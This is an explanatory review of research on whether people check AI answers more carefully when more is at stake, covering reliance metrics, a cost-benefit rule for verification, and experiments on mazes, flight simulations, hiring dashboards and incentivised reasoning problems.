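# How the stakes of a question affect whether people check AI answers

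## What counts as stakes, checking and reliance

AI systems usually answer questions correctly but are sometimes wrong, and people can either accept an answer or spend effort checking it. Research on this choice grew out of work on pilots and control-room operators who used automated aids. Since about 2020, researchers have run many experiments on how people use advice from AI. Most measure whether people follow the advice. Far fewer measure whether people check it, and even fewer vary how much depends on the advice being right.

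Suppose two people ask a chatbot for the most paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and both get the same answer. One wants the figure for a quiz, where a mistake would lose a point. The other is deciding how much to give a feverish relative who has already had several tablets, where a mistake could damage the relative's liver. The answer is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, and checking the leaflet in the packet takes a minute in both, so only the harm from an error differs. If each simply weighs that harm against the effort of checking, the second has much more reason to read the leaflet.

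Stakes here are what the person deciding, or someone else, could gain or lose depending on whether the answer is right. They depend on how the answer is used, not on its topic. For example, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared chatbot answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned $12 an hour and no one's health depended on their answers, so the stakes were those of a quiz despite the medical topic.

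### Money, described consequences and real ones

Money is the easiest stake to create and measure in an experiment. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One condition paid $0.50 for a correct judgment. Another paid the same but deducted $0.80 for a wrong one, which widened the difference between a right and a wrong judgment from $0.50 to $1.30. Haduong and Smith chose hotel reviews because misjudging one has no effect on the person judging it, so any pressure had to come from outside the task.

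An experimenter can also describe consequences that will never happen. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had people diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, while the other read that the disease was mild and the treatment low-risk. The first group could also lose a £4.50 bonus if its accuracy fell below 90%, and the second a £1.50 bonus if it fell below 75%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.) A difference between the groups could therefore come from the story, the larger bonus or the stricter accuracy target. It is also unclear how much effect the story had, because both groups gave the diagnosis a median importance of 5 out of 5.

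Haduong and Smith complain that many experiments on "high-stakes" subjects such as loan defaults have little tangible effect on the people taking part. This applies to most experiments that only describe the stakes. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) told 120 medical students to prescribe as if for a real patient, though the researchers acknowledge that errors in the simulation were "without consequence".

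Real consequences are harder to study. They can fall on the person deciding, on someone else, or on both to different degrees. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had made up, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to false chatbot answers. The lawyers risked losing money and reputation, and their clients risked losing the case.

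Being accountable for a result is also a stake, but it may affect checking only if the person feels accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalysed the data, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have led pilots to check more, or careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. The stakes an experimenter sets can differ from the stakes a participant feels, so an experiment that finds no effect may have failed to change how much participants felt was at stake.

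### Checking and its stand-ins

Checking, or verification, is any act that could reveal an error in an AI answer: opening a source, redoing the work, asking someone else. Reliance, or deference, means ending up with the AI's answer, whether or not one checked it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish both from skepticism, the recognition that an answer may be wrong. A person can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding any error. They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, since people can look for a mistake and miss it. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their review measure reliance, but Blanchard and colleagues credit only six with examining verification and two with examining skepticism. Researchers who did not observe checking have had to infer it, usually from poor substitutes.

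Time is the most common measure of checking. Johnson's high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis made with AI support, and was also wrong more often in the cases where the AI was wrong. Response time doesn't show whether participants spent the extra seconds counting a creature's symptoms again, which would be checking, or hesitating between their own opinion and the AI's.

Clicks on links are a closer measure of checking, because the linked page might contradict the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues logged clicks in several groups, one of which saw the chatbot's answer as a diagram of supporting and opposing points, each with an uncertainty score. That group opened links on about 32% of questions, against 56% for a group that saw no uncertainty information, and ran web searches on 25% against 34%. Despite the large difference in clicking, accuracy was 65% in one group and 66% in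 the other, and the time taken did not differ reliably either. One participant described verifying carefully by web search and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right, which is the score expected from guessing on two-way questions. Lyell and colleagues describe something similar in older research on automation, where some people opened every piece of information they needed and still followed wrong advice. They call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

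An override, in which a person rejects the advice, is often not evidence that the person checked it. Each of Lyell's scenarios contained one prescribing error, in many cases a wrong dose, and the students could open a standard drug reference at any point. When the software correctly warned of the error, students overrode the warning and made the error in 8.3% of scenarios. The reasons they typed in were commonly the condition being treated or that the patient took the drug regularly, neither of which shows whether the warning was right. When students overrode false warnings, many cited the drug reference. A count of overrides alone would not separate those based on checking from those that weren't.

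How often people override an AI also depends on how much effort it takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on how people review AI suggestions, participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions.

Asking people how much they trust the system is not an adequate measure either. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. Trust was lower when participants had checked the citations.

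Two terms from the older literature describe mistakes people make with automated advice. Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself, and so missing the cue's errors. It leads to errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when one knows the algorithm does better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) coined the term and traced the tendency to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Neither term simply means accepting or rejecting advice. For example, someone can look up the right page, misread it and accept a wrong answer without having skipped the search.

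### Answer, advice, answer

To measure how advice affects a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. In the standard design, participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then keep or change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad. Twenty of them used this design or a longer version of it.

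If each answer is simply right or wrong, the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can combine in eight ways. In four of them, the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. These cases reveal little about reliance, because a person who keeps their first answer may have relied on the AI or ignored it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses this limit. The cases where the person and the AI disagree are more informative.

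*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the right answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep the right answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Two other common measures need only the advice and the final answer. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice.

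In a hypothetical example, a person makes 100 decisions with an AI that is right in 70 and wrong in 30. The person never abandons a right answer that the AI supports.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | End right | End wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 15 |

RAIR is 12 out of 20, or 0.60. RSR is 6 out of 15, or 0.40. Of the 30 cases with wrong advice, 24 (9 + 15) end wrong, so overreliance is 0.80. Underreliance is 8 out of 70, or about 0.11.

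The figure of 0.80 follows the definition Johnson uses, the share of wrong-advice cases that end wrong, and it includes 15 cases in which the person was wrong before seeing the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave those out and count only the 9 of the remaining 15 cases in which the person gave up a correct answer after bad advice, which gives 0.60. They see an ethical difference between a person whom the AI misled and a person who could not have solved the problem anyway, though the difference is small for someone taking the wrong dose. Two studies can report different overreliance for identical behaviour, so their figures are comparable only when they use the same definition.

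The person in the example was right 65 times alone and 68 times with advice, though accepting every suggestion unread would have given 70 right answers. Suppose higher stakes make the person warier of the AI in general, but they don't check anything. They might switch to the AI's answer in only 8 of the 20 cases where it could have corrected them, and keep their own answer in 9 of the 15 where it would have misled them. Overreliance falls from 0.80 to 0.70, but the number of right answers also falls, from 68 to 67. Suppose instead that they check successfully, switching in 16 of the 20 cases and keeping their own answer in 12 of the 15. They then get 78 right. Successful checking raises both RAIR and RSR, while a general shift in trust raises one and lowers the other. A drop in overreliance therefore cannot show by itself that higher stakes made people better at finding errors.

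Schemmer and colleagues reason the same way about their experiment, in which 200 people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones for a bonus of 12 cents per correct answer. Without explanations from the AI, RAIR was 0.30 and RSR was 0.72, so participants mostly kept their first answers, right or wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, RAIR rose to 0.39, a borderline significant difference, and RSR barely changed. If people had only become more willing to follow the AI, RSR should have dropped.

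The design fits chatbots less well than it fits a program that labels reviews. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people use chatbots over many turns, so advice doesn't arrive at a single moment, and that one reply can be partly right. For example, a user may accept the name of a drug but doubt the dose. The paper recommends tracking whether users open sources and ask follow-up questions, as well as what they finally decide. Also, few people outside an experiment write down their own answer before asking. Doing so may make them think harder about the advice, or make them less willing to change their answer.

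### Three views

Researchers take three broad views of how higher stakes affect people who use AI answers. The first is that people check more because they have more to lose from an error. The second is that they take longer and try harder but still accept about as many wrong answers. The third is that their trust shifts towards the machine, a human expert or their own judgment, whether or not they check anything.

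## The view that people check more when more is at stake

One view is that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they could gain or lose, so they check more when more is at stake. People who accept a wrong answer may be making a sensible choice, because checking takes time and thought, and in many experiments a right answer earns little or nothing extra.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue for this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, against researchers who blame overreliance on mental biases. They write that overreliance is "not an inevitability of cognition". In their account, a person who sees an AI's suggestion can either rely on it or engage with the task, by solving it alone or by verifying the suggestion. Relying on the suggestion takes almost no effort but fails whenever the AI is wrong. Engaging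 takes effort but catches some of the errors. People choose whichever seems to offer more benefit for the effort, often without consciously weighing the two. For example, few people would let a program pick the reply to an important email from their boss.

The account also offers an explanation for why, in several earlier experiments, people accepted just as many wrong answers when the AI gave explanations as when it didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanations gave people no new reason to check. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photo, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they still had to estimate and add up.

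### When a check is worth making

The view can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d the chance that a check catches and corrects an error, and c the cost of the check. Someone who doesn't check expects to lose p × L. Someone who does check pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L, because the check misses some errors. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

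p × d × L > c

Suppose an online worker values their time at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute, and gets a $0.50 bonus for each right answer. Their checks catch 80% of errors, so d is 0.8. If the AI errs 5% of the time, a check earns them an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $0.50, or 2 cents, so it is worth making if it takes up to 6 seconds. If the AI errs half the time, a check earns an average of 20 cents and is worth making if it takes up to 60 seconds. The table gives the longest check worth making at other stakes and error rates.

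| Loss from a wrong answer | AI wrong 1% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 0.02 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| $0.50 | 1.2 seconds | 6 seconds | 60 seconds |
| $100 | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The same arithmetic applies to the two people who asked a chatbot about paracetamol. Reading the leaflet takes a minute, worth 20 cents. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, reading the leaflet is worthwhile for any loss above $5. If it is wrong once in 10,000 answers, the loss has to exceed $2,500. Most people would consider damage to a relative's liver a far greater loss than that, so the person with the feverish relative should read the leaflet even if the chatbot is almost never wrong, while the person doing the quiz has little reason to.

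The rule leaves out the chance that someone who checks will reject a right answer, for instance because they misread the leaflet. If this happens to a share f of right answers, the value of checking falls to (p × d − (1 − p) × f) × L. With p at 5% and d at 0.8, that value reaches zero when f is about 4%. Higher stakes don't restore it, because L multiplies the harm from bad checks as well as the benefit from good ones. So when errors are rare, only people who check fairly well have more reason to check as the stakes rise.

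People also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which an error that is still there is equally likely to turn up in any given minute. The longer someone has searched without finding anything, the more likely it is that the answer is right, so each extra minute is worth less than the one before. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that exists, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The best time to stop is then

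V = κ × ln(p / p*), where p* = κ / (L − R)

R is the time it takes to repair an error once someone has found it, and both L and R are in minutes. If the AI errs less often than p*, checking isn't worthwhile.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and causes a loss of 600 minutes if it gets through. The threshold p* is about 0.85%. It is worth spending about 9 minutes checking an answer from an AI that errs 5% of the time, and about 20 minutes if the AI errs half the time. Doubling the loss to 1,200 minutes adds only about 3.5 minutes of checking, but it halves the share of answers that go out with an undetected error, from 0.85% to 0.42%. If people respond to stakes in this way, they should miss fewer errors and spend longer checking when more is at stake.

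The formula uses the error rate that the person believes, which may be far from the real one. In Lijo's example, if the AI errs more than about 8.5% of the time, someone who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does stops checking 11.5 minutes too early and lets through ten times as many errors. Once those errors are accounted for, they lose an average of 33.5 minutes per task. Someone who thinks the AI errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers that checked figures in documents drafted by another AI. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, instead of in none. The experiment involved no people, so it provides little evidence about whether people behave this way.

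Users rarely know the error rate for the question in front of them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives users different stakes but assumes that they can see only how reliable the AI is overall. Suppose an AI errs on 5% of all questions but on half of those about drug interactions. A user who applies the rule correctly but relies on the average error rate will spend 6 seconds checking an answer about drug interactions with 50 cents at stake, when they should spend 60.

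Checking an answer also teaches a person how often the AI errs, which the rule for a single answer leaves out. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, argues that as errors become rarer, occasional checks do less to catch them and more to keep the user's trust realistic. Learning that an AI is very reliable takes many checks. By Lijo's calculation, a person would have to check 352 answers in a row without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

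Other models assume that people respond to reliability or stakes. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) assumes that people are more likely to make an optional check when the assistant seems less reliable. *PA-User* (2026) gives its simulated users a stakes score for each subject, from 0.20 for simple everyday explanations to 0.95 for medicine, and the users accept every answer if all the scores are zero. These simulations can't be evidence for the view, because the modellers built in the effect of stakes.

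### When someone else bears the loss

At work, the person who checks an answer often bears only part of the loss if it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI. A worker who uses the AI also decides how much effort to put into checking the result, and redoes the task if they find an error. The worker cares about their own reward for success, loss from failure and effort. The employer usually has more to gain and lose from the result, and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. The two therefore want different amounts of checking even if they agree about how often the AI is wrong.

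In the settings that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker gets 75% right by hand. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, and the employer bears 0.3 of the burden of the worker's effort. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes the worker 2.5 units of effort, and that a thorough check takes 1 unit and catches one AI error in six.

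Redoing a task takes the worker 2.5 units of effort and succeeds three-quarters of the time, and a success is worth 14 units, so each error caught is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5, or 8 units. The AI errs 35% of the time and the check catches a sixth of those errors. The check is therefore worth about 0.47 units to the worker but takes 1 unit to do, so the worker doesn't check. For the employer, the same check is worth about 1.1 units and takes 0.3, so the employer wants it done.

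The employer would have preferred the worker not to use the AI at all. Compared with doing the task by hand, giving it to the AI and not checking the output leaves the worker 1.1 units better off and the employer 1.85 units worse off. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. The worker accepts more errors than the employer would like because the employer bears most of the loss, not because the worker misjudges the AI or is biased towards it.

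In the model, people's behaviour can change abruptly. A worker who gets slightly better at spotting errors may switch from doing every task by hand to giving every task to the AI. If they still miss many errors, the quality of their work falls. The same can happen when the AI becomes more accurate, because people who are poor at checking may then stop working by hand.

An employer could raise the worker's stakes by giving them a larger share of the benefit from success. In the model, the same reward affects workers differently depending on how good they are at checking. The employer could also pay for checking directly if it is visible, which leads more workers to check. A real employer would have to be careful about what counts as checking, because Villavicencio and colleagues found large differences in how often people opened links but almost no difference in accuracy. Paying workers to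 open sources might therefore increase clicks without improving accuracy.

Huang and colleagues showed how to estimate the model's quantities from data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays, but they didn't test whether people make these choices. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 right alone and 15 with the AI, a difference too small to show that the AI made the clinician less accurate. The AI got 14 right by itself. Working with the AI took about a third less time. If the clinician started from the AI's reading each time, as the model assumes, they caught only about 9% of its errors. The data don't show whether higher stakes would have led to more careful checking.

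### The maze experiments

The best-known experimental support for the view comes from a 2022 preprint by Vasconcelos and colleagues, released when most research on AI advice still used simple prediction programs. They measured overreliance in five studies, in which a total of 731 online workers solved mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. The AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in a pilot. Participants practised with feedback, then solved the main set without it. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was.

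Study 1 varied the difficulty of the task by using easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50) mazes. Half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. Without the highlighting, people accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. The highlighting reduced overreliance on the AI in the hard mazes but made no clear difference in the easy or medium ones. This fits the view, because tracing a highlighted route saves much more effort in a large maze than in a small one.

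The next two studies varied the effort of using the explanation. In Study 2, some participants got the route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right") and had to follow it across the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who got no explanation. Study 3 made errors even easier to see. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, and one version showed the route in blue from that point on. The 15 people who saw the blue routes accepted none of the wrong suggestions. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject an AI's answer when its error is obvious.

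Study 4 tested the effect of stakes. Its 114 participants solved hard mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher bonus. People who saw the highlighted route, which made the answer easier to check, also accepted fewer than people who didn't. In the statistical analysis, this effect was more than twice as large as the effect of the bonus (2.47 against 0.93).

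The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes in Study 4, and the workers' basic pay came to $12 an hour. If their checks caught 80% of errors, then by this rule the higher bonus made about 30 seconds of checking per maze worthwhile, and the lower one 0.6 seconds. Workers might be able to trace a highlighted route in 30 seconds but not solve a 50-by-50 maze from scratch, which would explain why the highlighting mattered so much.

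Study 5 measured how many credits people would give up to avoid effort. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for solving one with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice until it settled near the point where participants had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They gave up more for the explanations that had reduced overreliance in the earlier studies, as the view predicts.

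It is less clear how far Study 4's result applies to stakes in general. Everyone experienced both bonuses, so the contrast was hard to miss. Someone who had just been earning 50 cents a maze may have stopped bothering when the bonus fell to a cent. The study shows a difference between the two bonuses, but not whether the larger one made people more careful than they would normally be. It also didn't measure checking directly. Participants could have accepted fewer wrong suggestions because they became warier of the AI in general, although after rejecting a suggestion they would still have had to find the right exit among the other three.

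A maze is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can follow the highlighted route by eye and see whether it crosses a wall, without an outside source or expert knowledge. In the rule's terms, d is close to 1 and c is small, so even a modest reward can make checking worthwhile. A wrong dose or an invented court case has no such visible sign of error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were "perfect" and their task low-stakes, and that people may weigh a loss differently from a missed bonus.

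The first three studies raise a different problem. They paid participants a flat $4, whether or not their answers were right. If only money mattered, no one should have checked, yet people clearly did when checking was easy. Some told the researchers that they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to be right or felt they owed the researchers an honest effort. The view allows for such motives, but they make it harder to test, because almost any amount of checking can be explained afterwards by supposing that the person cared enough about being right. Researchers can still test the prediction that people will check more if the reward rises or the effort falls and everything else stays the same. Study 4 tests the effect of the reward, as do later experiments with other bonuses.

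### Accountability

People can also have something at stake because they will have to answer for a decision. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, which is a duty to do something, from accountability, which is having to be ready to explain what one did. On the view that people weigh the effort of checking against the loss from a mistake, either could add guilt, embarrassment or blame to that loss.

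Much of the early work used a computer simulation of flying. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes one version. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while also watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

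These results don't fit well with a simple version of the cost-benefit view. The students underestimated the aid, thinking it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when it actually did so 94% of the time. They also knew that the gauges would show whether an instruction was correct. But they earned only course credit, and looking away from the joystick task may have had a bigger downside than it seems, so a defender of the view could still say that checking wasn't worth it to them.

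Accountability reduced automation bias in some experiments. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) proposed it as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then made people in a flight simulation accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias, missing fewer events and following fewer wrong instructions.

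In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. This pattern fits the rule, because an extra loss from being wrong adds twice as much to the value of checking when the aid errs 40% of the time as when it errs 20% of the time. However, the experiment was small, and it counted errors rather than checks.

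Wilkins asked whether accountability works when no one in authority is present. Forty people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed no one was collecting data. Expecting an interview changed how much people shared, as well as their own scores and the partner's, but it didn't significantly change the combined score. The two groups felt about equally prepared to justify their decisions.

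Professional pilots responded differently from the students. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more. Pilots answer for their decisions every working day, so the experiment may have added little to the accountability they already felt.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, recorded checking in more detail than these studies did. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants, first for one post and then for another. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each post it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening pages beneath the main screen.

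The control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. A third group read that European data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average per person | Control | Warned about errors | Told of their responsibility |
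|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second post | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Clicks on interview transcripts, second post | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Right choices out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right choices out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning about errors increased checking on the first three measures. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any of them. Neither group chose significantly better applicants than the control group, but everyone did so well that there was little room to improve. Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants. That could be because checking helped or because more careful people are also better at judging applicants.

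Participants who had read the reminder agreed more strongly that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible (3.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.6 in the control group). But their recorded clicks and page views showed no reliable increase. This is a reason to be cautious about the link between feeling accountable and double-checking among the pilots too.

With only about 30 people in each group, Kupfer and colleagues can't rule out a real effect of responsibility. They estimate that the reminder led people to open about two more detailed pages for the first post, but the data are compatible with anything from four fewer to eight more. An increase of eight would be larger than the effect they found for the warning.

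Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability improves performance when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the outcome. The experiments don't fit this explanation well. In their own experiment, participants who expected questions about their reasoning were accountable for how they decided, but didn't check significantly more than the control group. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, which is an outcome. Kupfer and colleagues also mention the simpler possibility that people in any experiment expect the researchers to judge them. If so, the control group may already have felt responsible, as the pilots did.

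The rule suggests another explanation. In the flight simulation described in Skitka's report, participants knew that the aid could be wrong. Kupfer's responsibility group read that they had to verify the ratings, but not that the ratings might contain errors. If they thought errors were very unlikely, a greater sense of responsibility would have added almost nothing to the value of checking. The warning directly raised how likely people thought errors were. No group received both messages, so the experiment couldn't test whether responsibility increases checking among people who already expect errors.

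## The view that stakes raise effort without improving error detection

People with a lot to lose may try hard to check an AI's answer and still not notice that it is wrong. On this view, people miss errors mainly because they lack the skill or attention to catch them, or because they misjudge how well they understand the subject, and higher stakes can't change that in the few minutes a decision usually takes. People spend longer on an answer when the stakes are higher, but they keep thinking in the same way about the same information.

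Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether their lease lets them leave early, and the chatbot misreads a clause. The tenant might glance at the lease if a week's rent is at stake, and read the clause five times if it's a year's rent. But if they don't know what the clause's legal terms mean, rereading it is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

On this view, people work harder to check an AI answer when more depends on it, but the extra work doesn't catch many more errors.

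### Large rewards and errors of reasoning

The strongest test of large incentives involved no AI. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions for no bonus, then two of a different kind for a bonus. The researchers randomly set the bonus at either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), a normal sum for such experiments, or 13,000 shillings ($130), which was more than the median student's monthly income.

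The problems covered four well-known errors:

- **Trusting a first thought.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
- **Neglecting base rates.** Of women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people guess far higher.
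- **Testing a rule badly.** Students chose which cards to turn over to test a claim, such as that every even-numbered card in a deck has a green back.
- **Anchoring.** Students estimated a quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to reach Jupiter, after seeing an irrelevant number.

The base-rate and card problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one. The intuitive card problem was about enforcing the drinking age in a bar.

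| Problem | Seconds per question, $1.30 bonus | Seconds per question, $130 bonus | Right answers, $1.30 bonus | Right answers, $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First thought | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, intuitive | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

The larger bonus increased the time per question by 39% on average, or 72 seconds. Across all five rows, the share of right answers rose by 3.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Only the improvement on the first-thought questions was statistically significant. On the anchoring questions, students took 24% longer, but the irrelevant number influenced them just as much.

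The results rule out a gain of more than 3 or 4 points on the abstract problems, but a gain of up to 14 points remains possible on the intuitive card problem, and up to 18 on the intuitive base-rate problem.

Specialists correctly predicted that bonuses would not eliminate errors, but they expected more improvement than occurred. Enke and colleagues showed 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how people had performed without a bonus and asked them to predict performance with a normal bonus and a large one. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% with the normal bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

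Each extra minute students spent was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Many were also confident in wrong answers. On the base-rate problems, where most answers were wrong, students' average confidence was 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7. Confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. Enke and colleagues conclude that these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort.

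The students had no AI answer to accept or reject and no reference book or expert to consult, so the experiment tests only whether people reason better when more is at stake, which is one part of checking. The first-thought questions come closest to checking an AI's answer. Anyone who tries the tempting answer can see that it fails, because a 10-shilling ball and a 110-shilling bat cost 120 shillings. These were also the questions on which the larger bonus clearly helped.

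### When pay improves performance

Camerer and Hogarth (1999) found a similar pattern in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, a review of 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay tended to help on tasks where effort alone improves the result, such as memory tests and clerical work. It made little difference when a task was so easy that most people did well anyway, or so hard that trying harder didn't help.

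They explain this by comparing thinking to production, with effort as the labour and skills and methods as "cognitive capital". Money can increase effort at once, but people build up skills and methods over days or years. In one of the studies they reviewed, people who earned money for right answers spent 5.7 minutes on a task instead of 4.2, yet their error rate fell only from 46% to 41%. The gain came from people who scored highly on one measure of intelligence, whose error rate fell from 44% to 21%, while the others did not improve.

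Extra effort can also make decisions worse. In another study from the review, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honours. They gave participants a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it would be hard to beat. Unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66% right. Participants who earned 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth say that findings of this kind need replicating. But people who try harder when using AI advice may likewise reject correct answers.

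Camerer and Hogarth chose their studies informally, so their review can't show how common each result is. They also point out that experiments are too short for people to acquire new skills. Outside the laboratory, someone with a lot at stake can take a class or ask for advice. The tenant with a year's rent at stake could pay a solicitor to read the lease, a form of checking that most experiments don't allow. The evidence for this view is therefore strongest when people have to rely on what they already know.

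### A test with AI advice

Johnson's experiment on the invented bone disease tests the view with AI advice. Participants looked at 40 "X-rays" of creatures made of eight blocks and had to diagnose the disease in any creature with at least two symptoms. They judged all 40 on their own, then saw them again in a different order with recommendations from an AI that was right on 28 and wrong on 12. Beforehand, they had practised on 20 images and seen the correct diagnoses. The AI was wrong on 6 of those, so participants had reason to know it made mistakes.

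Johnson analysed results from 52 people, 24 with low stakes and 28 with high stakes. The high-stakes group had a larger bonus (£4.50 rather than £1.50), a stricter accuracy target and a description of a life-threatening disease. Johnson predicted that this group would take longer, diagnose more accurately, accept fewer wrong recommendations and trust the AI less. The results supported only the prediction about time.

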